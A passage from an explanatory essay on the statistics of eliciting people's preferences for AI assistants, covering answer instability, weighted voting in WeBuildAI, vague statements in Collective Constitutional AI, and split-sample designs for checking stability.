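Gentle messages win, and surveying more owners only makes the wrong result look more certain. Ruling this out requires measuring how stable each side's answers are. Retesting a modest subsample would be enough, because the developer needs only the two slip rates, not an accurate profile of every owner.

Boerstler and colleagues may blame instability too much in one example. In a contested pair, 52.9 per cent of all choices went to patient A, and people departed from their own usual answer 13.6 per cent of the time. They argue that this makes it hard to be sure the group really favoured A. But if slips were equally common in both directions, they would have made the majority look smaller than it was. Correcting for them gives (0.529 − 0.136) / (1 − 2 × 0.136), or 54 per cent. The sample size is a better reason for doubt, because having only 52 people alone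 gives the figure a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

How much averaging helps also depends on how many people really share the decision. Nearly all participants in *WeBuildAI* thought that some groups should count for more than others. Their suggestions gave the staff of 412 Food Rescue 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Three employees shared the 46 per cent, so each had about 15 per cent. However many other people had voted, random errors would have cancelled out no better than among about 14 equal voters, since 1 / (3 × 0.153²) is about 14. In a group like this, the employees' answers need to be almost as steady as they would need to be for a personal assistant.

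Some shared errors come from the statements people vote on. Collective Constitutional AI, the project that used Polis to choose rules for a chatbot, selected statements with broad support across different clusters of participants, even if others had more votes in total. Klingefjord and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, list some of the results, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". They ask whether everyone who votes for such a statement holds the same value. People could vote exactly the same way a month later and still differ from one another in what they mean by "the right thing". The method would then score well on a retest, and a larger sample would not reveal the disagreement either.

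A precise average can also fail to match anyone's values. If 60 per cent of owners rate their wish for plain speaking at 9 out of 10 and 40 per cent rate it at 2, the average is 6.2, and an assistant set to 6.2 would suit neither group. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) calls it surprising that few papers on participatory machine learning deal with people whose values truly conflict. It also repeats a warning that crowdsourced dilemmas lose their local context, and cites a finding that Swiss residents had different preferences about self-driving cars from people in other countries. Adding more participants from the same place wouldn't correct for such local differences.

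Developers can test whether a group result is stable without surveying anyone twice. They can randomly assign 500 of 1,000 owners to be surveyed this week and the other 500 next month, then compare the share of each batch that gives a particular answer. The difference would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so a shift of more than six points would suggest that the group's answer had changed, perhaps because a well-known bakery chain had failed in between. If they also randomly give half of each batch a second method, such as a questionnaire instead of the chatbot, they can use the same 1,000 people to test whether the choice of method changes the result.
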